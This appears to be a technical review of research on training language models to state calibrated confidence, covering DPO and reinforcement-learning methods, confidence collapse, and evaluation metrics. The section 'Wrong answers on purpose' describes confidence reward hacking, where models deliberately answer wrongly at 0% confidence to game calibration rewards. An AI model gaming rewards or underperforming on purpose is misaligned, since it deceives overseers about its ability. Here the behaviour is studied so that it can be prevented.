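The model given more training with ordinary DPO has by far the best ECE, but always stating 9 out of 10 would have given it an ECE of 0.016. Although the CDPO model has the worst ECE, it is the only one of the three whose confidence is much use for finding mistakes.

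The spread of stated confidence fits these results. Leng and colleagues report that PPO-M shifted the distribution slightly away from 10, whereas CDPO spread it over more of the scale, with noticeably more low values.

CDPO may work better because it trains the language model directly on when to give each confidence score. PPO-M does this through a reward model, which is often inaccurate. The experiments don't isolate this difference, because the PPO and DPO versions also started from different models.

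CDPO still doesn't guarantee calibration, because its loss exaggerates preferences in the same way as ordinary DPO. Here $\beta$ was 0.01, so if the high number had a 60% chance of being preferred, a model trained to the optimum would almost always write it. Good calibration therefore depends on stopping training well before the optimum. CDPO also left some large errors, such as an ECE of 0.677 for Mistral and 0.566 for Llama on GSM8K with direct answers.

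### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues tried to correct internal confidence after preference training with calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), a round of SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct letter as the target. CFT reduced the ECE of four models from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%. Accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points while ECE fell by 10 to 17, so better answers explain little of the improvement in calibration.

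Xiao and colleagues didn't report AUROC. Their calibration plot for a Llama model shows accuracy close to confidence across several bins, which rules out a complete collapse. But the plot doesn't show whether CFT improved discrimination. The original model may have ranked its answers equally well but been too confident in all of them.

Temperature scaling mostly lowers confidence across the board, which makes it a useful comparison for CFT. On science questions from a dataset not used in training, temperature scaling did about as well as CFT for Llama (an ECE of 0.068 against 0.069) and better for Vicuna (0.022 against 0.033). CFT did much better for the other two models, with an ECE of 0.023 against 0.116 for Olmo 2 and 0.042 against 0.099 for Mistral. CFT must have done more for those two than apply a general correction, but it did not necessarily improve their ranking. A gain in ranking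 is plausible, since SFT raised AUROC in *Know When You're Wrong*.

A second version of the method, regularized CFT, also trains the model on the text of the questions and adds a penalty based on ECE. For Llama, it raised accuracy from 62% to 83% and lowered ECE from 0.195 to 0.090. Average confidence before training was at most 82%, so the rise in accuracy alone could explain the lower ECE.

Xiao and colleagues also trained the model with the ECE penalty alone, and it moved toward random guessing, with near-zero ECE and 25% accuracy. ECE is therefore a dangerous training target as well as an incomplete measure, because a model can minimize it by guessing at random.

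### CATTO

*CATTO* (Parikh, Panchal and colleagues, 2026) adds a calibration term to the DPO loss. At each token, the term penalizes the absolute difference between the model's confidence in its most likely token and an estimate of whether that token is correct. The estimate depends on how far the correct token's probability is above or below that of its strongest competitor. For rejected responses, the term reverses the estimate.

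Parikh and colleagues derive this term from the average absolute difference between confidence and correctness, which is an upper bound on ECE but not a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a confidence of 70% gives an average difference of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a confidence of 100% gives 0.30. Minimizing the average difference therefore favors 100% confidence in any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

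When Parikh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on five tasks, adding CATTO to DPO still reduced ECE on every task, by 2.2 to 7.6 points, to between 15% and 26%. The largest reduction was on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy also rose by 3.2 points.

Parikh and colleagues didn't report AUROC either, but they tested whether confidence can select good answers. They generated eight candidate answers to each question and kept the one with the highest confidence. With CATTO, this was more accurate than the model's usual single answer on all five tasks. On ANLI, a harder test of the same kind as SNLI, accuracy was 81.5% instead of 72.5%. With ordinary DPO, the method didn't improve accuracy on any task, and it lowered ANLI accuracy from 72.0% to 68.5%.

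This is evidence of discrimination between candidate answers to the same question, whereas AUROC usually measures discrimination between questions. If a model gives its best candidate 90% confidence and the others 60% on every question, it can choose well among the candidates, but all of its final answers have 90% confidence, so a user can't tell which ones to check.

### Pairs that share their claims and differ in confidence

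*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) applies DPO to the confidence of individual claims in long answers. The model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, breaks its answer into factual claims and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. An automatic checker compares the claims with retrieved evidence. A larger model then rewrites the confidence figures and the reasoning behind them, aiming for more than 0.8 on supported claims, about 0.5 on inconclusive ones and near 0 on unsupported ones.

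The rewritten version becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. Both contain the same claims, but unlike DCA's pairs, these pairs carry information about correctness because the target comes from outside evidence.

The table shows results on FactBench, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. It includes Liu and Wang's alternative, which replaces DPO with GRPO, using a reward based on the Brier score.

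| Training stage | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before confidence training | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| After DPO on confidence | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| Alternative: GRPO on confidence | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |

DPO improved discrimination while ECE stayed about the same and the Brier score got worse. GRPO slightly improved the calibration scores but did not improve discrimination. Liu and Wang give more weight to AUROC because ECE and the Brier score can favor a model that merely predicts its average accuracy.

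Their results imply that a model that made the same claims as the DPO version but always stated 82.5% confidence would beat the trained model on both scores, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.825 × 0.175 = 0.144.

When Liu and Wang used GRPO to reward correctness and calibration together, about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. They attribute this partly to the growing share of correct claims during training, which makes uniformly high confidence more rewarding.

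DPO also raised AUROC outside FactBench, from 0.598 to 0.656 on LongFact and from 0.618 to 0.688 on a biography-writing test. On LongFact, though, DPO only restored what an earlier training stage had lost, because AUROC had been 0.655 before that stage. On the biographies, the original Llama model's token probabilities already had an AUROC of 0.691. The comparisons also involve different claims, since DPO changed what the model wrote as well as how confident it was.

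*LoVeC* (2025), which also trains models to state their confidence in long answers, found a weaker effect of DPO. It examined whether the probabilities of the confidence values followed their numerical order, with values close to the model's choice more likely than distant ones. The order was clear after GRPO but only partial after DPO, where unrelated tokens often interrupted it. The two studies measured different things, since a model can separate right claims from wrong ones with a few values even if it hasn't learned how all the values relate to each other. But *LoVeC*'s result is consistent with the DPO loss, which treats confidence values as separate strings of text rather than points on a scale.

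## Does rewarding calibration directly prevent the collapse?

Rewarding calibration directly only partly prevents the collapse. Preference pairs such as CDPO's compare two responses, but reinforcement learning can score a stated confidence directly against whether the answer is correct. A well-chosen reward is highest when the model states its confidence honestly. In most experiments, discrimination improved along with calibration. But the trained models still tended to write the same few numbers, and one ended up stating about 80% for nearly everything.

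### A reward for honest confidence

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model reasons, answers and writes a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z$ = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

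$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average at 70% confidence and 0.40 at 100%.

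However, the extra reward for discrimination can be small. The average RLCR reward on a test is accuracy minus the Brier score. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the original model would earn 0.7575, the collapsed model 0.81 and the calibrated model 0.82. Always stating 90% would therefore achieve 84% of the calibrated model's improvement over the original.

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs to make many questions harder. In a second run, they rewarded only correctness.

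| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The model trained only for correctness collapsed. Its accuracy and ECE add up to 1 and its AUROC is 0.50, as they would if it always stated 100%. RLCR prevented this. The RLCR model's confidence carried information about individual questions, since it scored better than a model that gave the same answers but always stated 62%, which would have a Brier score of 0.235 and an AUROC of 0.50. RLCR also raised average AUROC on six datasets not used in training, from 0.54 before training to 0.68.

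### Why the concentration can persist

A reward can only teach a model about confidence values that the model writes. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to undo a concentration of values that exists before training. They sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. All three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and they stated high confidence in their wrong answers too.

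Their first proposition concerns the choice of a confidence value after a given question and answer. The model has a score $\eta_i$, called a logit, for each possible value, and these scores determine the probability $\pi_i$ of writing it. If $u_i$ is the expected calibration reward for that value and $J$ is the average over all values, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

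The push toward a better value is therefore proportional to how often the model already writes it.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" with probability 0.98 and "30%" with probability 0.02. The expected squared error is 0.63 for "95%" and 0.21 for "30%", so the rare value is much better. But because the model rarely writes "30%", the gradient for that value is only about 0.008, compared with 0.106 if the two values were equally common. In a group of eight responses, there is an 85% chance that none contains "30%".

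This limits how fast the model learns, but the gradient still points toward the better value, so the model in the example would switch with enough training. The proposition also considers one question and answer at a time, whereas an update to a real model's weights affects its confidence on many questions. Wang and colleagues trained for 160 steps, so their runs don't show whether the concentration would persist with much longer training.

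Their second proposition gives the cost of rarely writing a suitable value. If the model states a confidence within $\delta$ of the true probability $p$ with probability $m$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(q-z)^2] \ge p(1-p) + \delta^2(1-m)$$

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence gives an expected squared error of 0.21. If the model never states a confidence below 80%, the expected error is at least 0.21 + 0.5² = 0.46. The added error depends on how far the stated confidence is from the true probability, so repeating the same number is not penalized in itself. A model with a 90% chance of success on every question loses nothing by always stating 90%.

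Concentration hurts calibration when difficulty varies, as it did between the two mathematics tests mentioned earlier. The RLCR model's accuracy fell from 90.8% on MATH-500 to 51.8% on MinervaMath, but its mean confidence fell only from about 84% to about 75%. The model was therefore underconfident on the easier test and overconfident by about 23 points on the harder one.

### CalibSFT widens the range before reinforcement learning

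If a model rarely writes low confidence numbers, one remedy is to teach it to write them before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues do this with a round of supervised fine-tuning called CalibSFT. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 responses are right, the target is 0.70 for each right response and 0.20 for each wrong one. The average target is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.40, which equals the success rate.

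For many questions, the responses were all correct or all incorrect, so 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. To avoid teaching the model to favor these extremes, the researchers selected 349 responses for each of 100 target values. Correct responses have targets above 0.50 and incorrect ones have targets below it, so half of the selected responses are incorrect. CalibSFT trains the model on the confidence part of every selected response, but on the reasoning and answer only when the response is correct.

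The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of other kinds. All the training data were mathematical.

| Model | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

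Starting from CalibSFT improved both measures for RLCR and for the four other confidence-aware methods that Wang and colleagues tested. The improvement for RLCR held across three runs with different random seeds.

CalibSFT alone had a mixed effect outside mathematics. ECE fell by almost half, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612. Accuracy rose by only one point, so better answers don't explain the lower ECE. The model had learned to state lower confidence on unfamiliar questions without becoming better at telling which of its answers were wrong. It also wrongly lowered its confidence on GSM8K, where its accuracy was 95%, and ECE there rose from 0.034 to 0.306. RLCR training afterwards brought it down to 0.028.

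Outside mathematics, a model that gave the RLCR model's answers but always stated 50% confidence would have an average ECE of 0.19 and a Brier score of 0.25. The RLCR model itself did worse, scoring 0.31 on both. With CalibSFT first, ECE was 0.18, the same as for a constant 50%, and the Brier score was 0.23, only slightly better. The AUROC of 0.71 is stronger evidence that these confidences are informative, because no constant confidence could reach it.

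It is also unclear how much the wider range of confidence values matters. When Wang and colleagues skipped the equal sampling, the three most common values covered 92% of responses instead of 47%. ECE was slightly worse (0.164 instead of 0.142), but AUROC was slightly better (0.817 instead of 0.799). The comparison was made before reinforcement learning, the stage where a wide range is supposed to help. Some of CalibSFT's benefit may come from additional training on which answers were right.

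### Training curves and test results disagree

Wang and colleagues conclude that confidence-aware reinforcement learning reduced models' average calibration error during training without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With RLCR, CoCA and DCPO, ECE on the training problems fell from around 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. On the mathematics tests, however, RLCR raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824.

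The choice of training questions may explain the difference. The training procedure discards questions whose eight sampled answers are all right or all wrong. If the curves cover only the remaining questions, they leave out the easiest part of discrimination, telling problems the model always solves from those it never solves.

For example, suppose a model states 95% confidence on 100 answers to easy questions and gets all of them right. It states 60% on 100 answers to very hard questions and gets all of them wrong. It states 80% on 100 answers to questions of medium difficulty and gets half of them right. AUROC is 0.94 over all 300 answers but 0.50 on the medium questions alone.

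The results for individual tests are broadly consistent with this explanation. RLCR raised AUROC from 0.819 to 0.936 on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and from 0.761 to 0.941 on the 2026 AIME. Each AIME has only 30 problems, and the researchers sampled 32 answers to each, so a model can get a high AUROC by recognizing which problems it can solve. On MinervaMath, AUROC rose only from 0.608 to 0.616.

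Starting RLCR from CalibSFT raised its AUROC to 0.730 on MinervaMath and from 0.765 to 0.899 on MATH-500, but lowered it slightly on both of these AIME tests. RLCR taught discrimination on most of the mathematics tests, though unevenly, so the claim that it doesn't teach discrimination is too strong.

C3RL, another of the five methods, failed more clearly. After training, its most common confidence value covered 83% of responses to the mathematics tests, and AUROC was 0.684, below the untrained model's 0.719. ECE fell by 6.3 points, but accuracy rose by the same amount, so the lower ECE is not evidence that the confidence values became more informative.

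### Is the reward or the text format to blame?

Wang and colleagues blame the model's starting distribution, but two other groups have proposed different causes. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, blame combining correctness and calibration in one reward. A model's more confident responses are usually more accurate, so training that makes correct responses more common also tends to raise average confidence, even when the model is overconfident and its confidence should fall.

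Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), gives separate rewards to different parts of the response. The reasoning and answer earn a reward for correctness, while the confidence earns

$$R_{\text{conf}} = -\,|q - t|, \qquad t = \lambda \bar{z} + (1-\lambda) z$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the share of right answers among the sampled responses to the same question and $\lambda$ sets its weight. On five mathematics tests, DCPO had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR.

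Unlike RLCR's reward, this one isn't always highest when the model states its honest confidence. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. Stating the honest 70% gives an average error of 0.21, while stating 85% gives 0.15.

Ma and colleagues report that RLCR collapsed toward extreme values while DCPO produced a balanced distribution. Wang and colleagues found more collapse after DCPO than after RLCR. In their mathematics tests, the most common confidence value covered 59% of responses after DCPO and 33% after RLCR. On MinervaMath, DCPO produced a tall peak at high confidence. Part of the disagreement may come from Ma and colleagues' chart, which has a logarithmic vertical axis that makes rare values look much more common than they are.

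In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) find concentration under both methods and attribute it to writing confidence as text. If a model samples its number at random, with mean $\bar q$ and variance $v$, the expected squared distance from a target $t$ is $(\bar q - t)^2 + v$, so the randomness adds $v$ to the expected penalty. Training therefore encourages the model to write the same number each time it is in the same situation. As Fan and colleagues acknowledge, this alone doesn't explain why different questions end up with the same number.

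They do show that the written number can leave out useful information. They averaged over the probabilities of the digits a model could have written, instead of using the number it wrote. On programming problems, this raised the DCPO model's AUROC from 0.776 to 0.849 without any retraining. The RLCR model's AUROC barely changed, from 0.815 to 0.818.

Their own method, CREDO, reserves two tokens for high and low confidence instead of having the model write a number. It reads the tokens' relative probability and trains that probability directly toward a target. Among the most confident half of the mathematics answers, 98.6% were right with CREDO, 95.8% with DCPO and 95.2% with RLCR. However, a user who sees only the text can't see this confidence.

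The next table compares RLCR and DCPO across four papers. The first three used Qwen3-8B. *CALIBER* used two other models and a simplified DCPO that keeps the mixed target but not the separate rewards.

| Experiment | ECE, RLCR | ECE, DCPO | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, MATH-500 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| Ma and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 0.224 | 0.188 | 0.823 | 0.914 |
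| Wang and colleagues, MATH-500 | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.765 | 0.706 |
| Wang and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.936 | 0.888 |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 0.159 | 0.217 | 0.831 | 0.848 |
| Fan and colleagues, programming | 0.075 | 0.153 | 0.815 | 0.776 |
| *CALIBER*, 7B model | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.753 | 0.780 |
| *CALIBER*, 30B model | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.807 | 0.811 |

Neither method is consistently better. Even on the same tests with the same starting model, Ma and colleagues found that DCPO discriminated better, while Wang and colleagues found that RLCR did. Training details seem to matter at least as much as the choice between these rewards. But AUROC was well above 0.5 in every case, so neither method produced a complete collapse.

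The starting distribution has the best experimental support as a cause of the concentration. CalibSFT kept RLCR's reward and text format but reduced the share of mathematics responses with one of the three most common confidence values from 68% to 21%. A model trained with a combined reward and written numbers can therefore still produce a wide range of confidence values, although the reward or the format could make a narrow range more likely.

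### A model that almost always states 80%

*CALIBER* has the clearest example of a calibration reward producing a good ECE but almost no discrimination. In CoCA-lite, one of its comparison methods, the model states its confidence before it reasons and is rewarded for matching the share of correct answers among responses to the same question. With the 30B model, CoCA-lite had an ECE of 0.023 on a mathematics test, slightly better than RLCR's 0.029, but its AUROC was only 0.508, compared with 0.807 for RLCR.

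*CALIBER* describes these scores as consistent with nearly constant confidence. Its results on other tests support this and show what the constant was. The table applies the earlier formulas for constant confidence to the accuracy and ECE on each test.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence | Brier, reported | Brier, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits (mathematics) | 82.8% | 0.023 | 80.5% | 0.143 | 0.143 |
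| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 61.4% | 0.190 | 80.4% | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.183 | 80.4% | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 4.9% | 0.756 | 80.5% | 0.618 | 0.618 |

The implied confidence is almost identical on all four tests, even though accuracy ranges from 5% to 83%. The low ECE on BigMathDigits came from a nearly constant confidence that happened to be close to the model's accuracy there.

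The reward was sensitive to differences between questions, so in principle it could have taught the model to discriminate. *CALIBER* describes a problem with early confidence that probably explains why it didn't. All the responses to a question share the same target, so if the model writes nearly the same confidence in each, they get nearly the same calibration reward. GRPO learns from differences in reward within this group, and the correctness reward differs more, so the calibration reward has little influence on training. When the researchers trained early confidence together with other rewards from the start, it collapsed to a few values and never recovered.

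*CALIBER* proposes asking the model for its confidence both before and after reasoning. To avoid the collapse, the researchers first trained only the early confidence, for 100 of the 500 steps with the 30B model and 400 with the 7B model. Like CalibSFT, this gives the model a wider range of confidence values before the main training. The 30B model's final confidence had an ECE of 0.022 and an AUROC of 0.797 on BigMathDigits.

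Asking for confidence early doesn't always cause a collapse. CoCA-lite reached an AUROC of 0.681 with the 7B model. Full CoCA, which rewards the confidence and the answer separately, reached 0.807 on Wang and colleagues' mathematics tests.

### Wrong answers on purpose

A badly designed reward can also improve calibration by making the answers worse. If a model learns to give wrong answers and state 0% confidence in them, its confidence is perfectly accurate. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this *confidence reward hacking* and shows which rewards prevent it.

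Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. A reward gives no incentive for hacking if there is a function $h$ such that

$$f'(c) = (c-1)\,h(c), \qquad g'(c) = c\,h(c), \qquad h(c) \le 0, \qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the first two equations make the slope of its expected reward $h(c)(c-p)$. When $h$ is negative, the expected reward rises until $c$ reaches $p$ and then falls, so reporting $c = p$ is best. The final condition protects accuracy by ensuring that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence. The other conditions keep this advantage from shrinking as confidence rises, so increasing $p$ never lowers the best expected reward.

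RLCR only just satisfies the final condition, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling its penalty for miscalibration breaks the condition. The best expected reward for an honest attempt becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when the answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. At a 30% chance, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Under the original RLCR reward, the honest attempt would average 0.09.

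Tan and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on another modified version of HotpotQA. The table shows accuracy by difficulty. One of the rewards it includes adds a logarithmic score to correctness and also violates the condition.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with double penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
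| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward drove accuracy to nearly zero on DeepMath-103K, a difficult mathematics dataset. It did almost no harm on BigMath, an easier one, so an incentive to hack doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do it.

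Satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. One reward that meets it cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath-103K questions from 53% to 33%. The theory describes the best possible behavior under a reward, and training may not reach it.

AUROC can reveal a collapse but not this kind of hacking. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the other half, and reports these probabilities as its confidence. Its accuracy is 60%, its Brier score is 0.15 and its AUROC is 0.81. If it instead deliberately answers every question in the harder half wrongly with 0% confidence, its Brier score improves to 0.045 and its AUROC to 0.95. ECE is zero in both cases, and only accuracy gets worse, falling to 45%.

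## Which tests tell a collapsed model from a calibrated one?

Researchers can detect most collapses with data they already have, namely each answer, its stated confidence and whether it was right, for the same questions before and after training. The most useful tests on this data are AUROC and a comparison with a constant confidence. The remaining tests need token probabilities, new inputs or a second training run. They are worth running when a model's confidence tends to be higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones, but may be so only because some questions look harder than others.

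### The spread of the stated numbers

The cheapest check is a histogram of stated confidence before and after training. Three figures summarize it: the number of distinct values, the share of answers that the most common values cover, and the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers with value $i$. Entropy is 0 bits if a model always writes the same number, 1 bit if it splits its answers evenly between two numbers, and 6.66 bits if all 101 whole percentages are equally common.

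The histogram from before training matters because models' confidence outputs are already concentrated then. The six models that Dai and Wang tested used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and their entropy was between 0.95 and 1.88 bits. An entropy of 1 bit after training could therefore be a large loss or no loss.

Spread also predicts discrimination poorly. In the same tests, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest entropy, but GPT-5.2 had a higher AUROC (0.88 against 0.84) with only 1.42 bits of entropy. When Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B on the full range of confidence targets, the model stated 5% or 95% on 992 of 1,000 test answers. Its entropy was about 1 bit, yet 77% of the answers marked 95% were right, and only 22% of those marked 5% were. A model that picked its percentages at random would have far more entropy and an AUROC of 0.5.

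In his trivia study of seven small models, Cacioli used a formal screen whose thresholds he had registered in advance. It splits confidence at 50% and classifies a model's confidence as invalid in any of these cases:

- The model uses fewer than three distinct values, or more than 95% of its answers fall on the same side of 50%.
- At least 95% of its wrong answers have high confidence.
- At least half of its right answers have low confidence.
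- Low confidence is clearly more common on right answers than on wrong ones.

Cacioli predicted that at least four of the seven models would fail, and all seven did. The verdicts were the same on random halves of the questions. Replacing the percentages with ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", didn't help. With that prompt, five of the models got fewer than 5% of the questions right, apparently because the instructions disrupted their answers.

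The screen can also reject useful confidence scores. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the well-calibrated model states either 95% or 70%. It would fail the screen both for using only two values and for never going below 50%, although its AUROC is 0.72. An accurate model seldom has reason to go below 50%, so a failure on this screen is a reason to check AUROC before concluding that the model has collapsed.

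### The constant-answer baseline

Comparing the trained model with one that gives the same answers at a constant confidence takes one line of arithmetic. The natural choices for the constant are the trained model's most common confidence value and its accuracy on a separate set of questions.

The baseline works differently for ECE than for the Brier score, because a constant equal to the accuracy $a$ has an ECE of zero, which no model can beat. Cacioli's successfully trained Gemma would have an ECE of about 0.18, far worse than the near-zero ECE of a constant 50%. For ECE, the baseline can therefore show only that a low score is weak evidence against collapse.

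The Brier score gives a fairer comparison, because a model scores better than the constant whenever its resolution is larger than its reliability error. The trained Gemma's Brier score works out to about 0.21, against 0.25 for the constant. A model that scores worse than the constant may still rank its answers well, but anyone who uses its confidences as probabilities would do better to use its average accuracy for every answer.

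### AUROC, resolution and chance

AUROC is the most direct test for collapse because a model that always reports the same confidence can't score above 0.5. The score needs an uncertainty interval, whose width depends mostly on the number of right or wrong answers, whichever is smaller. If a model gets 900 answers right and 100 wrong, and its confidence varies but carries no information, the standard error of its AUROC is about 0.03, so anything from 0.44 to 0.56 is compatible with no discrimination. Increasing the number of right answers to 9,000 while keeping 100 wrong ones would only reduce the standard error to 0.029.

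To compare a model before and after training, researchers can draw questions at random with replacement, calculate both AUROCs on each draw, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is a paired interval. It is narrower than two separate intervals would suggest, because an unusually easy draw is easy for both versions of the model. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) recommends paired intervals when a study compares two confidence signals.

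Resolution, the term in the Murphy decomposition that rewards discrimination, has a bias that AUROC lacks. Small groups of answers differ in accuracy by chance, and these differences count as resolution. If $N$ answers fall into $K$ groups and confidence carries no information, the expected resolution is about

$$\frac{(K-1)\,a(1-a)}{N}$$

With 21 distinct values, 200 questions and 90% accuracy, this bias is 0.009, almost as much as the real resolution of 0.01 in the 1,000-question example. The bias is small for a collapsed model because it has few distinct values, so comparing it with the old model exaggerates its loss of resolution. The remedy is to shuffle each model's confidences among its answers many times and subtract the average resolution of the shuffled versions from the model's measured resolution.

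### How repeated values distort the tests

Some tests give wrong results when a model gives only a few distinct confidence values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found this problem with the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). To draw this curve, researchers reject a growing share of the least confident answers and plot the accuracy of the rest, and a larger area is better.

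If many answers share a confidence value, a threshold must reject all of them or none, so the curve has only a few real points. Some researchers join the points with straight lines. Others use steps, which hold accuracy at its last value until the next threshold that really exists. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared the two on four classification datasets with Qwen3-32B:

| Source of confidence | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, steps | Answers on the five most common values |
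|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Stated confidence, model gives two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Average of sampled stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Probability of the label token | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |

Agreement among samples fell from first to last, while the average of sampled confidences rose from fourth to first. Only the token probability, which rarely repeats a value, kept the same score.

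A fully collapsed model gives every answer the same confidence, so a threshold can only reject nothing, with accuracy $a$, or reject everything, where accuracy is 1 by convention. Joining these two points on the accuracy-rejection curve with a straight line gives an area of $(1+a)/2$, while steps give $a$. Random confidence scored 0.652 with steps in these experiments, so average accuracy was probably about 65%. A fully collapsed model would then score about 0.83 with a straight line, better than every method in the table. Steps are the right choice, as Merdjanovska and colleagues argue, because no threshold can achieve the accuracies along the straight line.

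ECE has a similar weakness when the common confidence values share a bin. Suppose a model assigns 91% confidence to half of its answers, of which 99% are right, and 99% confidence to the other half, of which 91% are right. With ten bins, all the answers fall into the top bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is zero. But the model gives higher confidence to the less accurate half, and its AUROC is 0.29. Grouping answers by their exact confidence value raises the ECE to 0.08. Dai and Wang also warn that a small change in the number of bins can move a large block of answers across a bin boundary.

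### Sensitivity, response bias and the scale

Psychologists separate how well a person's confidence tracks correctness from how confident the person tends to be. For a chosen cutoff, let $H$ be the share of right answers with confidence above it and $F$ the share of wrong answers above it. A simple measure of sensitivity is

$$d'_{\text{type 2}} = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A cautious model with $H$ = 84% and $F$ = 50% scores about 1. So does a bolder one with $H$ = 97.7% and $F$ = 84%. The bolder model states high confidence much more often, but the two have the same sensitivity.

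A related measure, meta-$d'$, puts sensitivity on the same scale as $d'$, which measures task performance. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Metacognition in LLMs* that the M-ratio, meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$, is 1 if confidence captures all the information behind the answers and lower if some of it is lost. They caution that these measures depend on how researchers elicit confidence and usually need constrained answer formats.

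Dai and Wang used meta-$d'$ to test whether the 0–100 scale itself worsens confidence ratings. All seven models in this comparison had a higher M-ratio on a 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale, rising from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A 0–5 scale was too coarse and gave every model its lowest meta-$d'$. When the allowed range was 60–100, responses still clustered near the top, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69. Even on a 0–73 scale, between 71% and 83% of responses were multiples of five.

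The confidence scale has to stay the same before and after training, or a change of format could be mistaken for a change in the model. Repeating the comparison on a 0–20 scale may also be useful, because it may reveal differences that don't appear on the usual one. The M-ratios need some caution because Dai and Wang derived both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ from stated confidence, whereas $d'$ usually comes from performance on the task.

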